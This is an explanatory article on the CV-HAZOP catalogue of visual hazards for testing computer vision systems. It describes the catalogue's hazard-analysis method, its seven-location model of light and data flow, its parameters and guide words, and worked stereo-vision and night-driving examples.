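# The CV-HAZOP catalogue of visual hazards: how it was built, ordered, filtered and illustrated

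## What the catalogue is for and the ideas needed to read it

CV-HAZOP is a published catalogue of situations that can degrade the output of a computer vision system. Computer vision extracts information from images and video, such as where the obstacles are, how far away a wall is, or which pixels show road. Researchers led by the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna compiled the catalogue for people who test such systems, especially where a mistake could injure someone. Each entry describes one way the lighting, the air, the objects in view, the camera or the software may differ from what a designer expected, and the problem that may result. HAZOP stands for hazard and operability study, a method that chemical engineers use to search a plant design for things that could go wrong.

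### Why testers need a list at all

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues asked which situations test data should cover and when a tester has tested enough to reach a conclusion. They had noticed that algorithms with high scores on public benchmarks often do rather badly in the real world. They thought this happened because hardly anybody examines the datasets used to test every new algorithm. They cite Torralba and Efros, who trained image classifiers to guess which dataset a picture came from. The classifiers succeeded, which means the datasets differ in ways they would not if each were a fair sample of the visible world.

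Software engineers divide quality assurance into verification and validation. Verification checks that programmers implemented the specification correctly. Validation checks that the result suits its intended use, including in difficult circumstances. A pedestrian detector that has no bugs may still miss people at dusk, in which case it passes verification but should fail validation. The usual verification methods work for vision software too. In practice, validating vision software means running it on test images and comparing its output with the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each image. This is harder than verification because someone has to choose the images.

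Benchmarking also uses images with known answers, but its purpose is to rank algorithms. A ranking can be sound even if nearly all the images are easy, as long as some algorithms do better on them than others. A tester learns very little from such a ranking about whether a system will work in fog.

Could one simply test everything? A pixel in an 8-bit monochrome image takes one of 256 grey values, and an image of 640 × 480 pixels has 307,200 of them. The number of different images is therefore

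256^(640 × 480) ≈ 10^739811.

Many of these are noise, or pictures that no sensor could deliver, but even without them there are too many to cover. The usual response is to record many real images and hope that they include the critical situations. In a short article on an early stage of the project, Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz list several problems with this approach. Even a very large collection may miss some critical situations. Recording is expensive, some situations are too dangerous to stage, and people usually have to produce the ground truth by hand, which introduces errors.

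Testers of other software get round the problem with equivalence classes. They divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try one representative of each. For a program that sells half-price tickets to children, testing one twelve-year-old and one forty-year-old covers much of the range. Nobody knows how to draw such boundaries for images, since no known formula picks out all the pictures that show a tree, or all those that do not show a car. The CV-HAZOP catalogue therefore defines its classes by what makes an image difficult instead of by formula. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, writing in *ERCIM News*, give the example of "all images that contain a glare".

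The cases in such an equivalence class are not strictly equivalent. A small glare in one corner and a glare across the whole windscreen belong to the same class, but a system that copes with the small one may well fail on the large one. One picture per class is therefore a minimum. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023), a dissertation that reprints four of the project's papers, advises that a test set should ideally show each hazard at steadily increasing strength, so that a tester can find the point at which the algorithm fails.

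Still, a list of difficult situations gives a workable answer to both opening questions. A test set is complete when it contains every listed hazard relevant to the task, and a new image is redundant if it shows only hazards already in the set. A tester can report that a dataset covers, say, 70 per cent of the relevant hazards, and can see from the remaining entries what to photograph next. Cutting redundancy saves time and removes a distortion from the average score, since a situation that appears in half the images accounts for half of that score.

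All of this is relative to the list, so a tester who has ticked every relevant entry knows only that the test set contains everything the compilers thought of, which may be much less than everything that can happen. Zendel accepts that no dataset can match the open world completely. The *ERCIM News* article promotes the method by contrasting driving a million kilometres with systematically selecting the right 100. This is best read as a hope, because Zendel and colleagues report no trial in the article that compared the two.

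### How a hazard and operability study works

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, people who know a system work through what could go wrong with it in a fixed order. They divide a model of the system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part's state. Then they apply every one of a standard set of short prompts, called guide words, to every parameter. Each pairing suggests a deviation from what the designer intended. The group decides what that deviation would mean in practice, what consequences it would have, and what could be done about it.

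Suppose a pipe is designed to carry 50 litres of a liquid ingredient a minute from a storage tank into a chemical reactor. The pipe is the part, and flow is one of its parameters.

- "No" applied to flow gives no flow at all. The tank has run dry, or someone has left a valve shut, and the mixture in the reactor comes out wrong.
- "More" gives a flow above 50 litres, perhaps because a control valve has stuck open. The reaction may then produce more heat than the cooling system can remove.
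- "Reverse" gives a flow from the reactor back into the tank, which can happen if the pump stops while the pressure in the reactor is high. The contents of the reactor then meet the entire stock of the ingredient.

An engineer asked only "what can go wrong with this pipe?" would surely think of the shut valve. Backward flow is easier to forget, and it may be the worst possibility here. The list includes "Reverse" so that somebody has to consider backward flow.

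The method involves no calculation, and its results depend on who takes part. Unlike ordinary brainstorming, it uses a grid of guide words and parameters, which keeps the group from skipping a part of the system just because nobody finds it interesting. Some pairings have no clear meaning, such as "Reverse" applied to the diameter of the pipe, and the group moves on.

Software engineers had adapted HAZOP before the AIT group did. The vision version keeps the procedure but replaces the tanks and pipes with seven "locations", from the light source to the algorithm. For example, applying the guide word "No" to an object's texture gives a uniform surface, such as a blank wall.

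The authors considered two other standard methods. Failure modes and effects analysis also starts from a system's components, but the analyst lists the ways each one can fail, then works out the effects, probability and possible countermeasures. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from a single bad event and reasons backwards through combinations of causes. For example, a car hits the one in front if its speed is too high and its braking is insufficient. The analyst then traces the causes of each of those conditions down to elementary events.

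Zendel and colleagues give two reasons for choosing HAZOP. It is feasible for systems about which the analysts initially know little, and its guide words are a source of inspiration that the alternatives lack. The first reason matters here because the system under study was computer vision in general, with no particular camera or task, so there was no single accident from which to build a fault tree. The things in a scene also do not "fail" in the ordinary sense. A wet road that mirrors headlights is behaving normally, so it fits poorly in a table of failure modes, but an analyst who applies the guide word "More" to an object's reflectance arrives at it almost at once.

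The point about inspiration is plausible but harder to assess, because the paper reports no attempt to apply the rival methods to the same model and compare the results. Choosing HAZOP also has a drawback. Failure modes and effects analysis requires the analyst to estimate how probable each failure is, but a CV-HAZOP entry has no field for that, so the catalogue doesn't show whether a blank wall is more likely than a cracked lens.

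### What counts as a visual hazard

A visual hazard is an element or relation in a scene, camera or algorithm that can reduce the quality of a vision system's output. A glare spot on a car bonnet is an element. A lamp and its mirror image form a relation when they are placed so that a program may mistake one for the other, though neither need cause trouble alone. The 2015 paper compares visual hazards to optical illusions in humans. This comparison is more helpful for the lamp and its reflection than for thick fog, which obscures the view for both people and cameras.

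Zendel remarks that hazards in this work mostly refer to a reduction in the quality of sensor data, which leads to a loss of functionality. Safety engineers usually use the word for something that can result in injury or death. Low sun that blinds a camera is dangerous if the camera guides a car but only annoying if it sorts parcels, so a user must know the application to judge how much harm an entry could do. Zendel connects the subject with the "safety of the intended functionality", a term from road-vehicle safety for the problem of systems that work as designed but still fall short of what the situation demands.

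The word "can" in the definition also matters, because an entry records a judgement by specialists in vision and testing that a situation may cause trouble. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so for a given algorithm.

"Robustness", the stated target of the tests, also has two meanings. Vision researchers generally mean that an algorithm copes with noisy or distorted input, and they have statistical techniques for this. Safety engineers mean the correct handling of abnormal situations, which sometimes means reporting that no reliable answer is available. The catalogue is intended to cover both meanings, as well as ordinary features of a scene, such as low contrast or one object hiding another.

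### Stereo vision in brief

Most of the worked examples come from stereo vision, the estimation of distance from two cameras. The cameras take a picture at the same instant, and a program looks for the spot in the right-hand image that shows the same point of the scene as a given spot in the left-hand one. Near objects shift a lot between the two images and distant ones hardly at all. The size of the shift in pixels is the disparity. For two parallel cameras, if *d* is the disparity, *B* the distance between the cameras and *f* their focal length expressed in pixels, the distance *Z* to the point is

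*Z* = *f* · *B* / *d*.

With *f* = 700 and *B* = 0.5 metres, a disparity of 35 pixels means a distance of 10 metres, and 7 pixels means 50 metres. If the measured disparity is two pixels too low, the first distance changes only slightly, to 10.6 metres, but the second becomes 70 metres.

The program only has to search for a match along one line in the second image, the epipolar line. The geometry of the cameras determines this line, and once software has corrected the images for lens distortion and misalignment, it is the same row of pixels as in the first image. Dense stereo vision repeats the search for every pixel and produces a full map of disparities.

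Much of the difficulty of stereo vision comes from this search. A blank white wall has no distinctive spot to match, while a picket fence has a dozen equally good matches along the same row. A large mirror can produce excellent matches for a reflected room that appears to be behind the glass but is not there.

Ground truth in stereo vision is the true disparity at each pixel. Researchers obtain it with a laser scanner, by projecting patterns of light onto an indoor scene, or by rendering the whole scene on a computer, which produces the true values along with the image. Real measurements can be incomplete. In one widely used set of driving images, the authors found that reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials had also disturbed the laser scanner, so the correct disparity was often missing in the areas they wanted to examine.

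### How the work appeared

The catalogue began as one component of a project on testing robots. AIT's records list a talk, *CV HAZOP* (2013), at a workshop that February. In October, *VITRO* (Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz, 2013) presented a system that generates artificial test images together with their ground truth. A user of the system describes the typical scenes of an application and selects critical circumstances from a list of hazards that the group had drawn up by hazard analysis. Zendel's dissertation describes the *VITRO* paper as a first sketch of the approach.

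The 2015 conference paper is about the list itself. It sets out the model of vision, the guide words and the procedure, and describes a trial on stereo algorithms. A longer version, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2017, describes the method more fully and has a larger experimental section.

In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, published the same year, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) rewrote the generic list as a checklist for stereo vision and used it to look for gaps in existing datasets. Their supplement includes the full checklist, which shows what the entries look like when adapted to a task.

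The group then turned to road scenes. WildDash, from 2018, is a set of driving images selected for the hazards visible in them, and WildDash 2, from 2022, is more than twenty times as large. Both are used to test segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. The catalogue kept changing during these years, and the publications give different totals for its entries, so a quoted total should be accompanied by its source. The 2023 dissertation combines the journal paper, the stereo study and the two road-scene papers, with an introduction that explains their shared terms.

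## Modelling the vision system as a flow of light and data

A HAZOP on a chemical plant starts from drawings of its pipes and tanks. The AIT group had no such drawings, so they had to make a model that included the scene in front of the camera and would fit a car, a factory robot and a security camera equally well. They based it on the idea that every vision program extracts information from images. A hazard is then anything that causes a loss of information between the scene and the program's output.

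### From the lamp to the output

In 2015, Zendel and colleagues described the flow in five steps. They began with an ideal in which the scene holds all the data the task requires and every interpretation needed to make sense of it. A camera can receive this data only as electromagnetic radiation, which they call light. As light leaves its sources and interacts with the scene, some of the information disappears or becomes distorted. The camera loses more when it converts the light into digital data. The algorithm then processes the data and may also lose or distort information, for example through rounding errors.

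Light leaves a source and crosses a medium, such as air, fog or water. It then either reaches the camera (the "observer" in the CV-HAZOP model) or strikes an object. Light that bounces off the object or passes through it crosses the medium again and may strike other objects, any number of times. For example, a headlamp may light a white wall, which lights the road, which faintly lights the underside of a parked car.

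In the model, light therefore carries information outside the system under test, and digital data carries it inside. Each transition may reduce, erase, transform or blend this information. For instance, haze reduces the contrast of a distant sign, and a shop window blends the goods inside with a reflection of the street.

"Information" here means data to which someone has given a meaning. CV-HAZOP uses this definition instead of Claude Shannon's mathematical one, which measures information in bits, by how unpredictable a signal is. A picture full of random rain streaks takes more bits to describe than a picture of the same road in clear weather, yet a driver learns less from it. The looser definition also covers phantoms, such as a car's mirror image in a puddle. The reflection adds something to the picture, but it counts as a loss of information if it leads a program to give the data the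 wrong meaning.

The 2015 wording treats any generation of light, and any interaction of light with the scene, as something that reduces information. Taken literally, that includes even the lamp that makes a room visible. The 2017 wording narrows this to unexpected generation of light and unwanted interaction.

### How five boxes become seven locations

The diagram of the model has five boxes: light sources, medium, object, observer and algorithm. In their *ERCIM News* article, Zendel and colleagues present roughly these boxes as the model's five locations, but the analysis uses seven. They added "Objects" because the loop in the diagram lets light interact with several things in turn, which creates effects that no single thing produces alone. They also split the observer into optomechanics and electronics. In 2015 they said only that they did this for convenience, but they later explained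 that the split makes the analysis less complex and lets analysts concentrate on different aspects of taking a picture.

| Location | What it covers | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Light Sources | The sun, lamps, projectors and anything else that emits light | A lamp in view overexposes part of the image |
| Medium | Whatever fills the space between things, including particles in it | Mist makes distant objects too faint to detect |
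| Object | One thing considered on its own | A black object looks like a shadow |
| Objects | Relations between things, such as hiding, shading and mirroring | A parked van hides half of a cyclist |
| Observer – Optomechanics | Lenses and aperture, and also how many cameras there are, where they stand and where they point | Reflections between lenses project the outline of the aperture into the image |
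| Observer – Electronics | The sensor, its exposure, and any processing before the data reaches the algorithm | A short exposure leaves details too dark to match |
| Algorithm | Everything the vision program does with the data | Rounding errors distort the result |

Users can easily confuse "Object" with "Objects", particularly because some parameters occur in both. For example, reflectance under "Object" refers to how shiny a thing is, whereas under "Objects" it refers to one thing being reflected in another.

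Optomechanics also covers more than lenses. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a copy of the published list with later users' annotations, places the spacing between cameras in this location. Entry 790 describes cameras that are close together, which makes stereo distances less accurate.

### What the authors took from other fields

The authors compare their model with David Marr's 1982 model, which describes vision in terms of human perception. In Marr's account, the visual system first picks out features such as edges in an image, then works out the depth and slant of the visible surfaces, and finally represents solid shapes. John Aloimonos and David Shulman later added the ideas of stability and robustness to Marr's model.

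The CV-HAZOP model starts at the light source, whereas Marr's stages start with an image and would all fit within the model's last component. This suits a search for hazards, since fog and glare degrade the image before any processing starts. It also means that the model covers how an image goes wrong in much more detail than how a program misinterprets a good one.

The authors took the model's general layout from information theory, where a message travels from a transmitter to a receiver and picks up noise on the way, but they did not adopt Shannon's measure of information.

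Sampling a signal too slowly loses information. By the sampling theorem, a signal that repeats *n* times a second needs more than 2*n* samples a second. With fewer, aliasing occurs, meaning that the samples fit a false, slower signal. For example, a lamp that flickers 100 times a second, filmed at 30 frames a second with short exposures, appears to flicker 10 times a second, because 100 is 10 more than 3 × 30. Entry 122 covers aliasing of a light pattern that changes too quickly, and lists the risk that the program interprets the artefact as a measurement. Pixels sample a scene in space in the same way, so a finely striped shirt can show broad bands in a photograph.

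The rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986, comes from computer graphics. Programmers use it to calculate what a virtual camera would record in a virtual scene. In its standard form it is

*L*(*x*, ω) = *E*(*x*, ω) + ∫ *f*(*x*, ω′, ω) · *I*(*x*, ω′) · cos θ′ dω′.

Here *L* is the light that leaves a point *x* on a surface in the direction ω, and *E* is the part of that light the point itself emits. The integral adds up the light *I* that arrives from every direction ω′ in front of the surface. The factor *f* describes how strongly the surface reflects light from ω′ towards ω, and θ′ is the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface.

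Zendel and colleagues note that the parts of the equation correspond to the influences at work when light from a scene enters a camera. These parts match the locations fairly closely, with *E* belonging to the light sources and *f* to the object. The arriving light *I* is the light *L* that left another surface, so the equation is recursive, just as the diagram loops back through further objects. The standard equation applies to empty space between surfaces and leaves out polarisation, so the analysts had to go beyond it to include fog and polarised light in the catalogue.

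In 2017 the authors added control theory to this list of influences. They refer to general systems theory and cybernetics, which study how a system acquires information from its surroundings, processes it and reacts. The addition seems to have changed very little. The seven locations stayed the same, and the flow still ends with processing, with no step in which the system reacts to the scene. This omission matters for a robot that turns its camera towards whatever it has just detected, because a mistake in one image affects what the next image shows.

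### Filing a hazard under its cause

The CV-HAZOP catalogue lists each hazard under the location where it first occurs. Every hazard that does harm eventually shows in the algorithm's output, so filing hazards by where they show would put nearly all of them under "Algorithm".

In entry 429 of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a scene contains more of a certain colour than expected, perhaps because a red lorry fills most of the view. The camera's automatic white balance, which is meant to correct for the colour of the lighting, wrongly shifts all the colours. The error occurs inside the camera, but the analysts filed the entry under "Object" because what was in view caused it. Similarly, a note in entry 89, which deals with the colour of light sources, says that an object that absorbs light and re-emits it at another wavelength belongs in the analysis of objects.

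There is a good case for this rule in a catalogue meant for every kind of vision program, because symptoms differ between programs. A puddle that mirrors the sky may make a stereo program report a deep hole in the road and a lane-marking detector report a bright stripe. The puddle causes both errors, and a tester can go out and photograph it, which isn't possible with a false alarm. Symptoms described in general terms are also rather uninformative, and variations on "object not correctly recognized" appear repeatedly in the catalogue.

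The rule is less convenient for someone whose system has already failed. An engineer who finds a white patch in an image wants to know what caused it. The lamp may be too strong, the surface too shiny or the exposure too long, so the entries for overexposure are spread over several locations.

### Effects that help

Some disturbances of a scene are deliberate. A structured-light system projects a known pattern, such as stripes, onto a surface and works out the surface's shape from how the pattern bends. The pattern provides the texture that ordinary stereo vision lacks on a blank wall. It also changes how the wall looks, so it would count as a distortion under a strict reading of the flow model.

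As the authors stated in 2017, the list leaves out such helpful interactions but includes the ways they can fail, such as when the patterns of several projectors interfere with one another. In entry 104, for example, the projected pattern has too little texture for the system to identify it. In entry 108 the camera captures only part of the pattern, and in entry 118 the projector fires too early.

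The same reasoning applies to parts of a scene that help the program although nobody installed them for that purpose. A reflecting surface can reveal hidden objects, as a mirror at a road junction shows a driver what is round the corner. Entry 710 covers a surface too far away for the program to use in this way. Entry 237 covers air or water without any particles, which is a problem for systems that track particles to measure how a fluid flows.

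Whether an effect helps therefore depends on the program. Too few shadows can confuse algorithms that use them (entry 2), and too many shadows can also confuse algorithms (entry 4). A generic list needs both entries, but a user with a particular task can strike out whichever does not apply.

A few entries left in the list fit the rule badly. Entry 248, for example, records that the camera can see further when there are fewer particles than expected, and it gives no risk. The entry is harmless, but it means users can't assume that every row describes something that can go wrong.

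### A wet road at night

In this invented example, a car is driving through a town on a rainy night. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a program that looks for pedestrians and other vehicles. A pedestrian in a dark coat is crossing 40 metres ahead, and another car is approaching. The entries applied to this scene are from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*.

Under "Light Sources", the headlamps of the approaching car shine straight into the camera and overexpose part of the image (entry 45). The pedestrian depends on the camera car's own headlamps for light, which has to cross the medium on the way out and again on the way back. If drizzle and mist remove 1 per cent of the light per metre, 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent, survives the 80-metre round trip. The drops also scatter light towards the camera and make everything behind them harder to recognise (entry 240).

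The coat falls under "Object". If it reflects 5 per cent of the light that reaches it, only about 2 per cent of the original light is left, before accounting for the spreading of the beam. Entries 475 to 477 describe an object that reflects no light, which a program may mistake for a shadow or miss. The wet asphalt reflects more light than a designer who thought only of dry roads would expect. It shows a second, upside-down pair of headlamps below the approaching car. Because this is a relation between two things, it falls under "Objects", where entry 709 covers a mirror image that the program reports as a real object.

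The camera comes next. Under optomechanics, the catalogue lists dirt on the lens, which blurs parts of the picture and adds a pattern of its own (entries 916 and 917). The same location covers camera movement. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 46 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, which is enough to blur anything close by (entry 904).

The electronics set the exposure time. A shorter exposure would reduce the blur but collect less of the faint light from the coat. The electronics also have to represent the scene's brightness with a limited range of numbers. If the camera gives the headlamps the highest 8-bit value, 255, and the coat is a thousand times darker, the coat would get a value of about 0.26, which rounds to zero. The pedestrian then disappears into the background, and no later processing of this image can recover the coat.

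The algorithm receives a picture with four headlamps and no visible coat, so it may report two cars and no pedestrian without making any error of its own. A hazard can also start in the algorithm. For example, the camera might clearly record a small reflective armband on the pedestrian, but the program might then delete it along with the raindrops because it removes isolated bright specks as noise.

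### Situations that fit more than one location

This example also shows where the rule of first occurrence gives no clear answer. The dark coat would be easy to see at noon, and a pale coat might be visible even in this rain. The pedestrian is hidden by the combination of coat, weak light and mist, so calling any one of them the first cause would be arbitrary. A tester can mark a picture with a separate entry for each, but the model has no location for the combination. "Objects" covers relations between things in the scene, but not, for example, the relation between a lamp and a camera. Entry 129, which describes an exposure that is not synchronised with a flickering lamp, is under "Light Sources", though one could equally attribute the problem to the camera's timing.

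The mirrored headlamps fit at least three locations. By the rule they should go under "Object", because the lamp works properly and the problem starts at the road surface. Entry 479 there describes reflected objects that a program mistakes for real ones. As noted earlier, "Objects" contains much the same hazard. Entries 6 and 7, under "Light Sources", describe mirrors that make it look as if there are more lamps.

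The procedure makes this sort of overlap likely. An analyst who applies "As well as" to the number of lamps will naturally think of mirrors, and so will another who applies "More" to an object's reflectance. The overlap does little harm in a search for hazards, since it is better to find a hazard twice than to miss it. It causes trouble when someone uses the list to count hazards, because one photograph of a wet road may match several entries that describe nearly the same thing.

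A raindrop on the windscreen is even harder to classify. It could be a particle of the medium very close to the camera (entries 266 and 267), a transparent object that is too near, or a blemish on the optics. The compilers evidently had the same problem, because entries 822 to 824, on a camera whose view is always partly blocked, refer the reader to the transparency of the observer, the transparency of the medium and objects that are too close. Testers working on the same dataset would do well to agree in advance which classification to use, or their counts will differ simply because they classified the same hazard differently.

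The camera can also be part of the scene. It may cast a shadow on what it is filming (entry 53) or appear in a mirror, where the vision system mistakes it for another object (entry 694). The flow in the model runs only from the scene to the camera, so these entries had to go under "Light Sources" and "Objects". The analysts still found both cases by using the guide words, which suggests that the model did not need to be complete to be useful.

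### One box for the algorithm

Six of the seven locations lie outside the vision program, and the seventh, "Algorithm", covers everything inside it. This one location can represent what nearly all programs do: take in data, rely on some calibration, calculate with limited precision and deliver a result. Dividing it further would have tied the catalogue to one type of program. For example, a classical stereo program compares small patches of two images and then filters the results, but a program that recognises faces in single photographs has no equivalent of the first step.

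The drawback is that the model cannot show where inside a program an error arose. One stereo program might find the wrong match for a fence post, while another finds the right match and then discards it as an outlier. Both errors belong to "Algorithm", although the programmers would need to fix different things.

Training is a more serious difficulty. A program that learns from examples takes its expectations from its training images, which were recorded earlier, in other scenes and often with other cameras. The model follows a single pass from scene to output and has no box for that earlier stage. In entry 198, a medium changes the colours of a scene, and detection fails because the training data came from unfiltered light. The analysts filed this under "Medium", but one could equally say that the hazard arose when somebody assembled a training set without such images. Filing it under "Medium"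 is more useful to a tester, who learns what to photograph, but a developer looking for gaps in the training data has to collect them from entries filed under various parts of the scene and the camera.

The border between the algorithm and the electronics depends partly on who wrote the software. The CV-HAZOP model counts pre-processing as part of the observer, so a noise filter built into the camera belongs to "Electronics", while an identical filter in the vision program belongs to "Algorithm". A team that buys a finished camera may not know which filters it contains. It makes sense for such a team to treat all processing before the delivered image as electronics, since only the camera's manufacturer can change it.

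## Choosing the parameters and guide words

The analysts needed a list of parameters and a list of guide words to search the seven locations for hazards. The catalogue's contents depend a good deal on how the authors chose these lists.

### What a parameter has to do

A parameter describes a physical aspect of a location, such as the colour of a lamp, or an operational one, such as the length of a camera's exposure. Zendel and colleagues wanted the parameters of each location to characterise it adequately. They had no formal test of adequacy, so the analysts used their judgement to choose the parameters.

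With too few parameters, the model describes a location poorly and the analysis will probably have gaps. If the analysts had described a lamp only by its position and brightness, they would still have found that it can be too strong or in the wrong place, but nothing would have made them think about its colour. The catalogue might then have lacked entry 75, on light of a single wavelength. Old yellow street lamps give off nearly this kind of light, and under them a red car and a green one both look greyish.

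Using too many parameters takes too much effort and creates redundancy. Analysts have to pair each new parameter with all 17 guide words, and at least three authors covered each location, so one more parameter means at least 51 more judgements. If a lamp had both "intensity" and "brightness" as parameters, the second would mostly produce the same hazards as the first.

### The five parameters of the medium

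The 2015 paper prints the parameters of the medium in full, as an example of how the authors described a location.

| Parameter | What it describes | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much the medium dims light, for each wavelength and unit of distance | Fog lets less light through than expected |
| Spectrum | The medium's colour, meaning which wavelengths it absorbs, whether equally in all directions or not | Water shifts the colours of everything in it |
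| Texture | Visible structure that comes from differences in density, or from a surface such as waves on water | An object under rippling water seems to be in pieces |
| Wave properties | Polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate) and coherence (how well they keep in step) | Haze polarises light more strongly over long distances |
| Particles | The effects of the particles that make up the medium | A snowflake close to the lens hides part of the scene |

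The definition of transparency can be written as a formula. If *t*(λ) is the fraction of light of wavelength λ that survives one metre, the light left after *d* metres is

*I* = *I*₀ · *t*(λ)^*d*,

where *I*₀ is the light at the start. In water that passes 97 per cent of blue light and 70 per cent of red light per metre, 86 per cent of the blue and only 17 per cent of the red remain after five metres. A white object at that distance looks blue.

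A medium's transparency at each wavelength determines much of its colour, so the spectrum parameter is partly redundant. Including it was probably still worthwhile, because the two parameters led the analysts to different problems. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, low transparency leads to weak contrast and underexposure (entries 183 and 184), while the spectrum entries deal with shifted colours (199 and 202).

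The list also lacks a parameter for how strongly the medium bends light. The analysts recorded refraction under transparency instead. Entries 188 and 189 describe two media of different "optical thickness", which change the path of the light and make an object appear displaced. Entry 187 treats media of equal optical thickness as if they also had the same refractive index, which is physically wrong. A metre of clean air and a metre of clean water both absorb little light, yet a straw in a glass of water looks broken at the surface. A separate parameter for refraction would have added 17 combinations and avoided the confusion.

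### Parameters of the other locations

The table lists the parameters that published material names for each location.

| Location | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Light Sources | Number, position, area, spectrum, texture, intensity, beam properties, wave properties |
| Medium | Transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties, particles |
| Object | Position, size, orientation, complexity, level of detail, spectrum, texture, reflectance, transparency, wave properties |
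| Objects (incomplete) | Number, positions, occlusion, shadowing, reflectance |
| Observer – Optomechanics (incomplete) | Aperture |
| Observer – Electronics (incomplete) | Exposure, quantisation |
| Algorithm (incomplete) | None in the excerpt of entries printed in 2015 |

The first three rows of the table are complete and contain 23 of the model's 52 parameters. The other four locations must share the remaining 29, of which the table names only eight. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis needs the full list, which the conference paper provides as supplementary material.

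A poster by AIT (2014) defines the eight parameters of light sources. Position means one chosen point of the lamp, such as its centre of gravity. Area, the size of the glowing surface, is a separate parameter because a long fluorescent tube and a small bulb may have the same centre but cast very different shadows.

The poster's definitions also separate texture from intensity. Texture is the distribution of contrast in the emitted light, and intensity is the factor that scales this distribution. In a slide projector, the picture on the slide is the texture and the strength of the bulb sets the intensity. If one part of the slide passes four times as much light as another, a bulb twice as strong doubles the light through both parts but leaves the ratio at four to one. An analyst can therefore consider a bulb that is too strong separately from a wrong picture.

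The parameter "beam width" in AIT's poster, meaning the opening angle of the beam, became the broader "beam properties" in the checklist. With the broader term, "Reverse" produced both a beam that is broad where it should be narrow (entry 146) and a beam that points the opposite way (entry 147), which has nothing to do with width. Broadening a parameter covers more situations without adding combinations, but makes the parameter vaguer.

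Among the object's parameters, complexity mostly concerns shape and the number of features a program could use to recognise the object. A plain ball has very little complexity. Level of detail concerns how the object's appearance changes with distance. A tree looks like a green blob from far away and a mass of separate leaves from close up. An object that looks the same at every distance is also a hazard, because a program may be unable to tell a small one nearby from a large one further off (entry 403).

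Several parameter names occur in more than one location, with slightly different meanings. For a lamp, the spectrum is the light it emits; for a medium, the light it absorbs; and for an object, its own colour. Texture is a pattern of light in a lamp's beam, a variation in the density of the air, and usually a surface pattern on an object.

### The 17 guide words

Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, describes the deviations that HAZOP teams look for as departures from the design intent. A chemical plant has a design intent, but the weather and the clothes of people in a street do not, so the guide words in CV-HAZOP usually describe departures from what somebody expected of a scene. The generic catalogue doesn't specify the expected values, which depend on the application. For example, sunlight that is far too strong for a camera in a warehouse may be normal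 for one on a car.

The meanings and examples in this table follow those of Zendel and colleagues.

| Group | Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | The parameter yields no information | A surface reflects no light at all |
| Basic | More | The parameter is above the expected level | The average frequency of the light is higher than expected |
| Basic | Less | The parameter is below the expected level | The medium is thinner than expected |
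| Basic | As well as | The situation has an additional element | Two lamps shine on the same object |
| Basic | Part of | Only part of the expected element is there | One object hides part of another |
| Basic | Reverse | The logical opposite of the intention occurs | A lamp casts a shadow instead of giving light |
| Basic | Other than | A different situation replaces the expected one completely | A lamp emits a different pattern of light |
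| Space | Where else | "Other than" for positions and directions | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
| Space | Spatial periodic | The parameter has a regular effect in space | A lamp projects a repeating pattern |
| Space | Spatial aperiodic | The parameter has an irregular effect in space | An object has a random pattern on it |
| Space | Close / Remote | One thing is near to, or far from, another | Distant objects look too small |
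| Space | In front of / Behind | The effect depends on position relative to other objects | One object completely hides another |
| Time | Early / Late | Something departs from its schedule | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Time | Before / After | A step happens out of order, relative to other events | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
| Time | Faster / Slower | A step has the wrong timing | An object moves faster than expected |
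| Time | Temporal periodic | The parameter has a regular effect in time | A light flickers at 50 hertz |
| Time | Temporal aperiodic | The parameter has an irregular effect in time | A lamp cuts out at random |

The first seven guide words are standard in any HAZOP, and the other ten were adapted or added for vision. The examples only illustrate the meanings, and the analysts could interpret a guide word in other ways.

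Some of the basic guide words seem similar, but "More" and "Less" concern quantity, while "As well as" and "Part of" concern what the situation consists of. For an approaching car with one dead headlamp, applying "Less" to the number of light sources gives a scene with too little light in some places (entry 3). Applying "Part of" gives an expected arrangement of lamps with a piece missing, which a program may confuse with some other arrangement (entries 9 and 10), so it might report a motorcycle. An analyst who had only "Less" would probably have thought of the darkness but not of the car being mistaken for a motorcycle.

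The difference between "Reverse" and "Other than" is smaller. The checklist describes one "Reverse" entry for reflectance as a special case of "Other than" (entry 487) and one for transparency as an extreme case (entry 511). Still, "Reverse" sometimes produces an idea that "Other than" is too vague to suggest. For example, applying "Reverse" to the area of a light source suggested that a lamp is also a solid object that can block light (entries 66 and 67).

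### Why space and time needed their own words

The flow through a pipe at a given moment is a single number that can be too high, too low, zero or negative, and the basic guide words cover all of these cases. A picture also has a spatial arrangement, which these words don't cover. For example, a tiled wall may have exactly as much texture as the designer expected, so "More" and "Less" reveal no hazard, but its tiles are all alike and a stereo program can easily match the wrong ones. The analysts found this hazard by applying "Spatial periodic" to the texture of an object (entries 457 and 458). They also applied it to the positions of several objects and found that a program can mix up identical objects in a row (entries 584 and 585).

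Position needs its own guide words because "more position" means nothing until someone decides what there is more of. "Where else" avoids this problem, since a lamp or an object can be somewhere other than where a designer expected it.

Because some guide words describe time, the authors could leave out parameters for motion. An object in the model has a position, an orientation and a size, but no speed. "Faster" applied to position describes an object that moves sideways during the exposure and leaves a smear (entry 305). Applied to orientation, it describes the circular blur of a spinning object (entry 365). Applied to size, it describes a blur that spreads outwards, as from a balloon inflating quickly (entry 341).

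The pair "Faster / Slower" adds 52 combinations, one for each parameter. Three separate parameters for speed, spin and growth would have added 51, but the pair is more useful because it also covers changes in everything else, such as a lamp whose brightness changes during the exposure (entry 136) or a sunset that slowly alters the whole scene (entry 138).

The separate guide words for regular and irregular change reflect what a program can do about each. If a light moves back and forth on a fixed cycle, the scene's appearance varies in a way that the checklist calls "learnable" (entry 37), but if the light moves at random, the program can't predict the next image (entry 38). However, regular change carries a risk of aliasing.

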